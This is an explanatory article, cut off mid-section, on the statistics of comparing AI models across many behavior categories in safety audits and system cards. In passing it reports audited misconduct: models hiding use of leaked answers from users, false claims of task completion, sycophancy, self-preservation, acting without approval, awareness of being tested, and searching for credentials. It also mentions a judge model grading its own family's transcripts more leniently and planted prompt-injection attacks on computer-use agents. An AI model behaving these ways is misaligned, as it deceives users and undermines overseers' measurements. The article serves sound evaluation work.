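# Multiple comparisons across behavior categories in AI safety audits

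## What does a safety audit compare, and how are the differences reported?

Before an AI company releases a new language model, it usually tests how the model behaves and publishes the results in a document called a system card or model card. As part of that testing, the company runs a safety audit, which puts the new model and some of its older models through the same simulated situations and scores how badly each one behaves. Auditors score many kinds of conduct separately because a single grade would hide too much. Each kind is called a behavior category, although developers also use the terms metric and dimension. Examples include sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or agreement, and willingness to help with fraud. If the new model does worse than an older one in some category, the difference is called a regression.

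Audit scores vary partly by chance. Language models produce their answers partly at random, the test situations are only a sample of what real users might do, and the grader is often a language model too, so running the same audit twice on the same model will give slightly different scores. With one category, an analyst can use ordinary statistics to check whether a gap between two models is larger than this variation would explain. With dozens of categories, some gaps will look convincing by chance alone, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. The report's writer also chooses which of these dozens of results to mention.

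### Sixty metrics from one set of transcripts

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs one of the broader audits of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a full description of it. (The two names stand for one model with two levels of safeguards, and the main audit results are for Mythos 5.1.)

The audit starts with a mostly handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Some are attempts at misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave unprompted, and others are routine work or open-ended exploration. An AI model, the investigator, acts out a scenario with the model under test, the target. The investigator writes the target's instructions, plays the user and supplies tools, some simulated and others running on isolated computers. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.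 Anthropic used two investigator models, and each ran the conversation scenarios once, for a total of about 4,100 sessions per target. A separate judge model then reviews the transcripts and scores them on a scale that goes up to 10.

The judge scores every transcript on nearly every dimension, leaving out only those that could not apply at all. Even a conversation about personal finance gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. This can catch misconduct where nobody expected it, but it also makes the average score in a narrow category depend heavily on how many scenarios gave the target a chance to misbehave in that way. If only 80 of the 4,100 sessions offer such a chance, and a new model scores two points worse in each of them, its average rises by just 0.04. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often difficult to interpret and recommends using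 the scores mainly to compare models.

By count, the audit has sixty named metrics in seven groups.

| Group | Metrics | Examples | Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior and cooperation with misuse | 20 | Fraud; harmful sexual content; accepting unverifiable authorization | Slightly worse overall than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| Inappropriate uncooperative behavior | 3 | Refusing harmless requests; ignoring explicit constraints | Similar to recent models, with fewer ignored constraints |
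| Misleading users | 8 | Sycophancy; false claims of having completed a task | Somewhat more honest, otherwise broadly similar |
| Other concerning behavior at the model's own initiative | 10 | Whistleblowing; self-preservation; acting without a required approval | Slightly more approval problems than Opus 5, slightly less unprompted probing of boundaries |
| Factors that affect the reliability of the assessment | 6 | Illegible thinking; speculation about being in a test | Thinking slightly less legible and faithful than Opus 5's |
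| Character traits | 10 | Warmth; condescension; intellectual depth | Often better than Mythos 5, behind Opus 5 |
| Out-of-scope cyberoffense and related behavior | 3 | Motivated reasoning | Level with Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

The sixty comparisons all use the same transcripts and the same judge, and several of the metrics overlap by design. If the target helps a simulated user commit fraud, that session can raise its scores for fraud, cooperation with human misuse, and "misaligned behavior", a catch-all metric for many kinds of concerning conduct. An unlucky batch of sessions can therefore shift a whole group of scores at once.

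Anthropic charts each metric as an average with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows the chance error in the average. Its written commentary discusses only some of the metrics, such as four of the twenty in the misuse group. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic confirms that it left one borderline result unmentioned because the result was within noise. In three of the groups, arrows mark the metrics for which one direction is clearly better, which implies that a change in an unmarked metric in those groups is not clearly an improvement or a regression.

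The reported result also depends on which older model is the reference. Anthropic mainly reports that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is a demanding standard. When it came out in July 2026, Anthropic described it as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5.1 only with Mythos 5, it could have reported the same scores as an improvement.

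Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints and hallucinates inputs "significantly" less than recent models. In ordinary English the word means "by a lot", but in statistics it means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of this size, which can be true even of a very small gap. The audit section doesn't report p-values, the usual measure of how rarely chance would produce such a gap, so readers have to go back to the charts to work out which meaning applies.

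For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported some results from a related review of the audit transcripts as the share that scored 6 or higher on a 1 to 10 scale, rather than as an average. For the model's awareness of being in a test, that share was 43%, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 means that the awareness connects to a concrete choice the model makes. The share is easier to interpret than an average, but it would show no change if a model's typical score went from 2 to 5.

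Launch announcements condense the audit results further. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and included one chart of the overall score. Most people who read about a new model will see only this kind of summary and won't read the full chapter.

### Telling a difference from noise

Anthropic's card compares two models in a test of agents that operate a computer. An automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material that the model would read, and made 2,800 attempts against each model. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, which raises the question of whether the newer model is more robust.

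The analyst begins with the null hypothesis, the assumption that any observed difference between the two models is due to chance. Under that assumption, each of the seven successful attacks was equally likely to be against either model, like a coin toss. Seven tosses can come out in 128 ways, and 58 of those are splits of five to two or more lopsided, in either direction. Dividing 58 by 128 gives a p-value of 0.45, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. This one is well above that threshold, and Anthropic rightly describes the difference as not distinguishable from noise.

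The calculation behind the 0.45 assumes that the models are equally robust, so 0.45 is not the probability that they are.

For larger numbers, analysts use the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Anthropic also runs an honesty test, MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. The version it uses has 904 prompts. In an imaginary comparison, model A contradicts itself on 90 of them, for an honesty rate of 90.0%, and model B on 118, for a rate of 86.9%. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.00 percentage points for A and 1.12 for B.

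A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If an auditor repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is 88.1% to 92.0% for A and 84.8% to 89.1% for B.

The two intervals overlap, between 88.1% and 89.1%. Many readers will look at a chart like this and decide that the models are not reliably different. But the right question is how large the chance error is in the *difference*, and if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

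SE(difference) = √(1.00² + 1.12²) = 1.50 points

The difference is 3.1 points, a little over twice its standard error. Its 95% interval, 0.2 to 6.0 points, excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.04. The difference is significant even though the two individual intervals overlap.

Checking by eye whether two models' 95% intervals overlap can hide a significant difference, because the check adds the two margins of error as if both estimates were off by the full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens. When the models have equal standard errors, a gap becomes significant at 2.8 standard errors, but the intervals keep overlapping until 3.9. Any gap between those values looks like a tie on the chart even though it is significant. If the intervals do not touch, the difference is significant, at least for independent estimates. Anthropic presents all sixty metrics with separate intervals,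 so a reader who judges by overlap will miss some regressions that a direct test would catch.

#### Pairing

The calculation so far doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same 904 prompts. Some prompts are so hard that almost any model fails on them. When both models fail on one of these, the analyst learns something about the prompt but nothing about which model is better.

Suppose A and B failed together on 60 prompts. Then A alone failed on 30, B alone failed on 58, and the whole comparison rests on those 88 prompts. The difference is still 28 prompts, or 3.1 points, but its standard error drops from 1.50 points to 1.03 and the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.003. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. For scores in general, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across scenarios, the formula is

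SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

*r* is larger when the same scenarios tend to be difficult for both models, and a larger *r* makes the comparison more precise without requiring more sessions. In the MASK example, *r* is about 0.5.

Anthropic's audit uses the same list of scenarios for every target, so an analyst with the underlying scores could subtract one model's result from the other's, scenario by scenario. Pairing the scores this way would probably help less than it does with fixed prompts, because the investigator reacts to what each target does and two sessions from one scenario can go in different directions. Scores from the same scenario should still be somewhat correlated, but the published charts show one interval per model and don't use that correlation.

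#### Clustering

Repeated runs of one scenario have the opposite effect, as the seven successful attacks from the computer-use test show. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. Fable 5.1's two failures occurred in two different scenarios, whereas all five of Opus 5's occurred in one. Fable 5.1 therefore failed on fewer attempts than Opus 5 but in more scenarios. The coin-toss calculation treated Opus 5's five failures as separate pieces of evidence, but they are closer to one weakness that the attacker found and exploited repeatedly.

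Each scenario in the behavioral audit has just under two sessions on average. If a scenario provokes bad behavior, both sessions will tend to score badly. When every scenario has *m* sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same scenario is ρ, the squared standard error is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if all sessions were independent. With two sessions per scenario and a correlation of 1, the second investigator would add no information. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so the standard error is 22% larger and 4,100 sessions carry about as much information as 2,700 independent ones.

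A simple way to handle both pairing and clustering is to average each model's sessions within each scenario, then subtract the old model's average from the new model's. This gives about 2,100 differences, one per scenario, and the standard error of their mean is the correct one to use. Anthropic labels its audit charts "Shown with 95% CI" but does not explain in the audit section whether the intervals account for repeated scenarios. If they do not, they are somewhat too narrow for each model's average, but may still be too wide for comparing models because they leave out the pairing.

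Intervals of this sort don't cover errors that would persist however many sessions were run. The judge in this audit was Claude Mythos 5, which is also one of the models being compared. If a judge is slightly too lenient toward one style of answer, it will be too lenient in all 4,100 sessions, and this bias won't widen the interval around the average. Even a small bias can matter when the differences between models are small. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

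### How OpenAI and Google report their comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, compares the model mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using many separate tests instead of one large audit. The reporting format varies by test. A table of resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals) includes 95% intervals, but a table of harmful outcomes in realistic workplace software gives only percentages.

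Small changes are hard to interpret without confidence intervals. In the workplace table, Astra leaked data in 4.3% of runs under its basic setup and in 4.5% after OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy should reduce such leaks, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it did, from 14.1% to 8.8%. Chance is the obvious explanation for Astra's 0.2-point increase, but readers can't check this from the table because it has neither standard errors nor the number of runs.

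OpenAI summarizes its tests with challenging prompts by saying that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. It doesn't define "on par" with a number, and a claim about all the evaluations together is a different hypothesis from a claim about any one of them. For users under 18, it reports gains in six out of six categories, which is informative even without the individual scores. If the two models were equally good and the six results were independent, the probability that all six would favor Astra is 1 in 64. The probability that all six would favor the same model, whichever it was, is 1 in 32, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. It is doubtful that six tests of one model's caution with teenagers are independent, and if their results tend to rise and fall together, six gains out of six are less surprising.

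On tests that combine text with images, Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI adds that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Many cards offer less than this, which at least names the regression and tests it. But a non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no change. They may also be compatible with a sizable worsening, especially when there are few prompts. The 3.1-point gap between the imaginary models A and B was significant on 904 prompts, but on 300 prompts the same gap would have a standard error of 2.6 points and an unpaired p-value of about 0.23. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models. Anthropic attributes the lack of statistical significance to the small sample.

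Statistically, OpenAI's best comparison is a simulation of its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, held the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn, which makes the comparison paired. A monitor then assigned each turn a category of misalignment and a severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

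For rare events like these, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. Here the difference is 39 and its standard error is √107, or 10.3. The p-value is around 0.0002 even without any gain in precision from pairing, so the drop in serious flags is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence for any single kind of misconduct is far thinner. OpenAI's monitor tracks 11 categories. If the 107 serious flags were spread evenly, each category would have about ten for both models combined, and with ten flags even a split of eight to two has a p-value of 0.11. An audit can therefore establish that the total improved while having very little evidence about individual categories, where a regression would show up. The share of tasks with a flag at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials became more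 frequent. OpenAI's launch page, *Safety overview* (2026), summarizes the alignment results by stating that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". It cites the halving of serious flags as support and does not mention credentials.

Google's shorter model cards report changes in scores but not the scores themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card has a table of percentage-point differences from the previous model, with improvements in green, regressions in red, and no column for uncertainty. On automated tests of text safety, where lower is better, the new model's score changed by −8.14 points. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same kind of table, with a text safety change of +0.10 points labeled "non-egregious". If lower is better there too, this is a tiny regression, equal to one response in a thousand. Google writes above the table that the model outperforms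 its predecessor on safety and tone. The difference may well be noise, but readers can't judge its reliability from the color coding, which shows only the direction of the change.

Relative changes are even harder to assess. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google reports that its Gemini 4 Carbon model took 26% fewer actions beyond the scope of its task. If the count fell from 50 to 37 over the same number of tasks, the p-value is about 0.16 and the improvement could easily be luck. With a fall from 500 to 370, the p-value would be about one in 100,000.

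Google published much more about Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment that partly covers cheating and overreach. But the blogger thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google switches the reference model, comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. Readers of Anthropic's cards also have to make informal judgments. For Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi noticed some decline on the harmlessness measures but decided it was too small to worry about, partly because most of the rates were still very high.

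Each p-value and 95% interval above applies to a single comparison. Anthropic mentions no adjustment for the number of metrics in the section on its behavioral audit, and OpenAI mentions none in its sections on model safety and alignment. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with three earlier Claude models on 60 metrics already gives 180 possible comparisons, enough for some to pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

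## How many differences between two models would appear by chance?

When two models behave identically in some category, a test at the 5% level still declares a difference 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a false positive. If the models are identical in all *m* categories and the significance level is α, the expected number of false positives is

expected false positives = *m* × α

Forty categories at the 5% level give 2, and the sixty metrics in Anthropic's audit give 3.

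To see why, we can score each category 1 if it produces a false positive and 0 if it does not. For a category without a real difference, the score averages α over many repetitions of the audit. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected number of false positives is α times the number of such categories. *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (Gordon, Glazko and colleagues, 2007) shows that this holds for tests with any kind of dependence, so it applies even when the categories influence each other. If ten of the forty categories have really changed, the expected number is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5.

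The probability of at least one false positive is called the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of comparisons counted together. For independent tests it is easy to work out. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all *m* avoid one with probability (1 − α)^*m*, so

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − α)^*m*

If the tests are independent and α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 87% with forty categories and 95% with sixty. At the much stricter α = 0.001, this chance nearly equals the expected number of false positives. With forty categories, the chance is 3.9% and the expected number is 0.04.

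Half of all false positives make the new model look worse, so a reader who looks only for regressions will see, on average, one false alarm across forty unchanged categories. The chance of seeing at least one is 64%.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports 60 tests of whether particular kinds of prompt edits went with better or worse performance on particular kinds of reasoning tasks. Eleven tests passed the 5% level, compared with three expected by chance, and only two survived a correction for the number of tests. The other nine are probably a mixture of real effects and flukes, but the uncorrected p-values don't show which are which.

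### More models and more snapshots

Every additional reference model adds a full set of comparisons. The 180 possible comparisons between Mythos 5.1 and three earlier Claude models would produce nine false positives on average if all four models were identical. Comparing every pair among the four would take 360 comparisons and produce 18 false positives on average.

Unpublished comparisons also count toward the number of comparisons to correct for. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models on a knowledge test and highlights the gaps between adjacent models. It corrects for all 36 possible pairs, though, because the ranking depends on all of them.

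Comparisons that share a model are not independent. If the new model gets an unlucky batch of transcripts on fraud, it will look bad on fraud next to every older model. When all the models have equal and independent errors, the errors of two comparisons that share one model have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated the six pairings of four equal models and found that chance to be 19%, compared with 26% for independent tests.

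Developers may also test several versions of the same new model. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and reports results for the final one unless it notes otherwise. It also reran a smaller version of the behavioral audit, with about 720 scenarios, on models with their safeguards switched on, and published some of those scores.

If a developer audits five snapshots in forty categories each, it makes 200 comparisons and should expect ten false positives. This is harmless if the developer uses the early audits to find problems and then publishes a fresh audit of the final model, but not if it picks the snapshot with the cleanest audit and publishes that audit. If no snapshot differs from the old model, a single audit has a 36% chance of showing no significant regression, but the chance that at least one of five independent audits shows none is 90%.

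### An invented audit of forty categories

Suppose an auditor compares a new model with an old one in 40 categories. In each category, a judge reads 950 transcripts per model and marks whether each contains the misconduct. The rates are near 5%, so the standard error of one model's rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/950), or 0.71 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two models is √2 times as large, or 1.0 points.

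The standard error is 1.0 point, so a difference of 2.4 points equals 2.4 standard errors. The difference in a category is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 points, or about 19 transcripts out of 950, and seven categories meet that threshold.

| Difference, new model minus old (points) | The new model is | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| +3.6 | worse | 0.00032 |
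| −3.1 | better | 0.0019 |
| +3.0 | worse | 0.0027 |
| −2.4 | better | 0.016 |
| −2.2 | better | 0.028 |
| +2.1 | worse | 0.036 |
| −2.0 | better | 0.046 |

The other 33 differences do not pass. All forty together average zero, and their variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 2.0.

Chance would rarely produce seven differences across forty independent tests. *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* (2009) describes a natural extension of the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least *k* false positives. For forty independent tests and *k* = 7, it is 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. The variance also suggests a real difference. Chance errors alone would give a variance of about 1.0, and would produce a value of 2.0 or more in about one in 5,700 audits. If the errors are independent, the two models almost certainly differ somewhere.

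Two is only the average number of false positives, and an audit of forty unchanged categories will have four or more about 14% of the time. We therefore can't subtract two from the seven differences and conclude that five are real, and the subtraction wouldn't show which five anyway. A p-value of 0.016 would be fairly convincing in a single comparison, but it is unremarkable among forty, because the largest difference exceeds 2.4 points in about half of audits where nothing has changed.

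The evidence for a worsening is weaker than the evidence for a change of some kind, at least by count. Three of the seven differences are regressions, and three or more apparent regressions would occur by chance in 8% of audits. A count ignores how far each result lies beyond the threshold, however, and +3.6 is well beyond it. (The largest difference of forty is also likely to overstate the true change.)

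### When errors move together

The figure of 1 in 300 would be right if each category had its own transcripts and its own judge, but in audits like Anthropic's all the categories share both.

The *Scorer* page in the documentation for Petri, an open-source audit tool, lists 36 default dimensions that overlap much as Anthropic's metrics do. One covers "concerning" behavior, another covers behavior that "warrants attention for any reason", and a third covers clearly bad actions with no hesitation or pretext.

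A judge's general impression can also affect several scores at once, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade student essays on several criteria. After statistical adjustment for essay quality and for the strictness of each judge, the remaining errors on different criteria still had an average correlation of 0.26. (Trained human graders show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse.)

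Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among the cheaper models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs for this reason. In the forty-category audit, separate calls would increase the number of judge calls from 1,900 to 76,000 and would not remove the dependence that comes from using the same transcripts.

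Correlated errors make false positives less likely to appear at all, but more likely to appear together. Suppose two categories are each tested at the 5% level. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75%, and the chance of two is 0.25%. If their errors are identical, both categories give a false positive 5% of the time and neither does otherwise. The expected number of false positives is 0.1 in both cases.

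The same thing happens on a larger scale with forty categories. The table assumes that the models are identical in all of them.

| Relation between the forty errors | Expected false positives | Chance of none | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 2 | 43% | 8% |
| Eight groups of five, with identical errors within each group | 2 | 66% | 6% |

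With eight groups of five, the number of false positives in an audit is either zero or a multiple of five. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) uses the same extreme case to study dependence between genes, and finds that identical groups of size *m* leave the mean of the count unchanged but multiply its variance by *m*. In the audit, this raises the variance of the number of false positives from 1.9 to 9.5.

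When there are many tests, even moderate correlation between them can make the number of discoveries vary much more. Gordon and colleagues simulated comparisons of 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two groups. Raising the correlation between genes from zero to 0.4 made the standard deviation of the number of discoveries about five times larger.

*A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) calls this behavior "bursty" and suggests estimating the common factors and removing them before testing. In an audit, the simplest version would be to subtract the average difference across all categories from each category's difference. That would remove a shared error but would also hide that a model had become slightly worse at everything.

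Correlated errors could explain the seven significant differences in the invented audit if separate groups of categories each had their own shared error, since one group could move up while another moved down. A single error shared by all forty categories is a poor explanation, because it would push them in the same direction, and the seven are split three to four with an overall average of zero.

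Correlations between categories could also explain the high variance. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) credits Efron with showing that correlation can substantially shift chance results and change how spread out they are. If the categories formed eight correlated groups of five, chance alone would give a variance of 2.0 or more in about 4% of audits, compared with 0.02% if they were independent. Real differences are still the more likely explanation, but the evidence for them is much weaker than 1 in 5,700 suggests.

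### Better in six of six categories

If the categories were independent, OpenAI's six gains out of six for users under 18 would have a 1 in 64 chance of arising between equally good models. Correlation between the categories raises that chance. For example, if each category's error has two parts of equal typical size, one shared by all six categories and one specific to that category, the correlation between any two categories is 0.5.

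The new model looks better in every category only if the shared error favors it by more than any of the six individual errors counts against it. These seven quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that the shared error is the largest is therefore 1/7.

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, analyze the general problem. For two categories with normally distributed errors and correlation ρ, the chance that both favor the new model is

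1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This probability is 1/4 for independent categories and 1/3 when ρ is 0.5. No equally simple formula exists for six categories, but an expression that Pinasco and colleagues quote for equally correlated variables gives the probability numerically. At a correlation of only 0.2, the chance of six gains is 5.5%.

Doubling these probabilities gives two-sided p-values of 11% at a correlation of 0.2 and 29% at 0.5, compared with 3% for independent categories. Even a weak correlation therefore makes six gains out of six non-significant at the 5% level, at least when the size of each gain is unknown.

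Changing the judge can make one model appear better in every category, even if the models behave the same. When Sunkavalli switched graders from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A new model could easily gain this false advantage if a developer compared its scores with old scores from a stricter judge. Using the same judge for both models avoids this problem.

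An analyst who has the individual transcripts doesn't need to guess the correlation between categories. If both models faced the same scenarios, the analyst can randomly swap the two models' labels within each scenario, recompute all six differences, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of repetitions in which all six differences favor the same model is the p-value for the sweep. Each transcript keeps all its scores during the swaps, which preserves the correlation.

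## Which comparisons should be corrected together, and for which claim?

A developer might use the hypothetical audit of forty categories to claim that the new model got worse at refusing fraud, that it got worse in at least one category, that it got worse in none, or that it is better overall. Each claim requires rejecting a different null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Correct for forty tests? | Result in the invented audit |
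|---|---|---|---|
| The model got worse on fraud | It did not get worse on fraud | No, if the auditor singled out fraud before seeing the results; otherwise disputed | Supported if the fraud difference is at least +1.96 points |
| At least one category got worse | No category got worse | Yes | Supported by the +3.6 |
| No category got worse by 3 points or more | At least one category did | No, but all forty must pass their own test | Not supported |
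| The model is better overall | Its overall score is no better | No, if the auditor chose one overall score in advance | Not supported, because the average difference is zero |

The claim "at least one category got worse" needs a correction because a false positive in any of the forty tests could make it seem true. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.00125. The +3.6 result passes with a p-value of 0.00032, but the +3.0 result, with a p-value of 0.0027, does not.

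The claim that a model is "better overall" depends on a single number, so there is only one chance of a false positive, provided the auditor chooses that number beforehand. An auditor who computes an average score, a count of serious flags and a catch-all rating, and then reports whichever looks best, has made three comparisons. A model can also be better overall and still be worse in some categories. For example, OpenAI flagged credential searches more often in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor.

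A developer can also claim that at least a certain number of categories changed. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), which deals with comparing two algorithms on many datasets, describes a test for such claims. This partial conjunction test checks whether at least *u* of *N* null hypotheses are false. In a simple version, the analyst multiplies the *u*-th smallest p-value by *N* − *u* + 1. For "at least one category changed", this is 0.00032 × 40, or 0.013. For "at least two changed", it is 0.0019 × 39, or 0.074, which is above the 5% level. The multiplier shrinks as the claim covers more categories, and for "all forty changed" it is 1.

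### Showing that no category got worse

A finding of no significant regression doesn't show that nothing got worse, though developers often report one to reassure readers. The same is true of OpenAI's non-significant result on hate. In the invented audit, a difference of +1.9 points would not be significant, but its 95% interval would extend to almost 3.9 points.

Correcting for forty comparisons weakens the reassurance further, because a difference must then reach 3.23 points to be declared significant. Audits would miss a real 3-point worsening in a category 59% of the time.

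To support the reassuring claim, the auditor has to assume that a category got worse until there is evidence otherwise. The auditor must first set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable worsening. The margin has to be greater than zero, because no finite audit can rule out a tiny worsening. If it is 3 points, the null hypothesis for each category is that the new model is worse by at least 3 points. The auditor rejects this at the 5% level if the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below 3. With a standard error of 1 point, the difference must be below 1.36.

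A 3-point margin is wide when the misconduct rate is 5%, since it allows the rate to rise to nearly 8%. A 1-point margin would be more reassuring, but it would take about nine times as many transcripts to get the same precision relative to the margin.

#### The intersection-union test

Forty such tests still have to be combined. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed how to do this for a buyer checking a product against several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as breaking strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

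Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it needs no correction. Suppose the fabric really fails the flammability standard. The buyer can accept it only if it passes the flammability test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass eight other tests can't raise that probability. The same argument works for any property and any number of properties, and it doesn't assume that the tests are independent.

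By the same reasoning, if the new model is at least 3 points worse in some category, the chance that it passes all forty of the audit's tests is at most 5%. Berger shows that this chance comes closest to 5% when the model only just fails the standard in one category and far exceeds it in all the others.

The price is that a good model often fails. A new model that is identical to the old one passes one category with probability 0.91. If the categories are independent, it passes all forty with probability 0.91⁴⁰, or about 0.025 (using the unrounded 0.912). An auditor with an 80% chance of clearing an identical model would need a pass probability of 0.9944 in each category:

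3/SE − 1.645 = 2.54, so SE = 0.72 points

The squared standard error is inversely proportional to the number of transcripts, so raising the chance from 2.5% to 80% takes only 1.95 times as many transcripts, or about 1,850 per model in each category instead of 950.

Positive correlation between the categories' errors makes the identical model more likely to pass all forty categories, because unlucky results tend to fall in the same audits. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the model passes all forty 42% of the time, even with the original 950 transcripts.

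The audit's actual results fail the test. The differences of +3.6, +3.0 and +2.1 are all above 1.36, so the developer can't claim that every category stayed within the margin. Failing the test doesn't prove that any of these three categories worsened by 3 points.

Clinical trials lose power in the same way when a drug has to work on several outcomes at once. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for drug companies, gives the example of two independent outcomes, each with an 80% chance of success, which leaves a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The FDA recommends careful thought before requiring more than two outcomes. It rejects compensating by testing each outcome at a looser significance level, such as 6% or 7%, and recommends a larger sample instead.

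### Where to draw the boundary of a family

For any claim that needs a correction, the auditor has to decide which comparisons belong to the same family. In the invented audit, the answer depends on this choice.

| Family | Comparisons | p-value needed | Difference needed (points) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | Depends on the category |
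| Each group of five related categories | 5 | 0.01 | 2.58 | +3.6, −3.1, +3.0 |
| All forty categories | 40 | 0.00125 | 3.23 | +3.6 |
| All forty categories against five older models | 200 | 0.00025 | 3.66 | None |

Small groups make regressions easier to declare, but each group adds another chance of a false positive. With eight independent groups of five, the chance of at least one false positive in the audit is about 33%. This may be acceptable if different teams use the groups for different decisions, such as one team for fraud and another for self-harm. Correcting each group separately is misleading if the developer combines the results of all the groups in one summary.

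Correcting each group of metrics separately can also require stronger evidence for a more serious problem if its group is larger. Anthropic's audit has twenty metrics for harmful behavior and misuse but only three for inappropriate uncooperativeness. If each group were its own family, a regression with a p-value of 0.01 would count as significant among the three metrics for uncooperativeness but not among the twenty for harmful behavior and misuse.

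Adding older models has a similar effect. The +3.6 comes from comparing the new model with one predecessor. If the developer adds four more reference models and corrects over all 200 comparisons, the adjusted p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.064 and the regression is no longer significant, even though the original comparison hasn't changed.

Whether to use the larger family depends on the claim. If the developer always planned to compare the model with its immediate predecessor, the other four comparisons answer different questions and there is little reason to include them. But if someone searches all five for the worst result and then announces a regression, the larger family is appropriate because any of the 200 comparisons could have produced that result.

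This sensitivity is one of the main complaints against corrections. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that corrections make the interpretation of a finding depend on how many other tests someone ran. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that choosing a family is somewhat subjective but not arbitrary, much like choosing a sample size or a significance level. He also quotes the statistician Rupert Miller, who wrote in 1981 that there are no "hard-and-fast rules" for drawing a family's boundary.

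I would add one rule for audits, which is that the boundary should be public before the results are.

 An auditor who draws it afterward can usually find a family that makes an unwelcome regression disappear.

### The dispute over correcting at all

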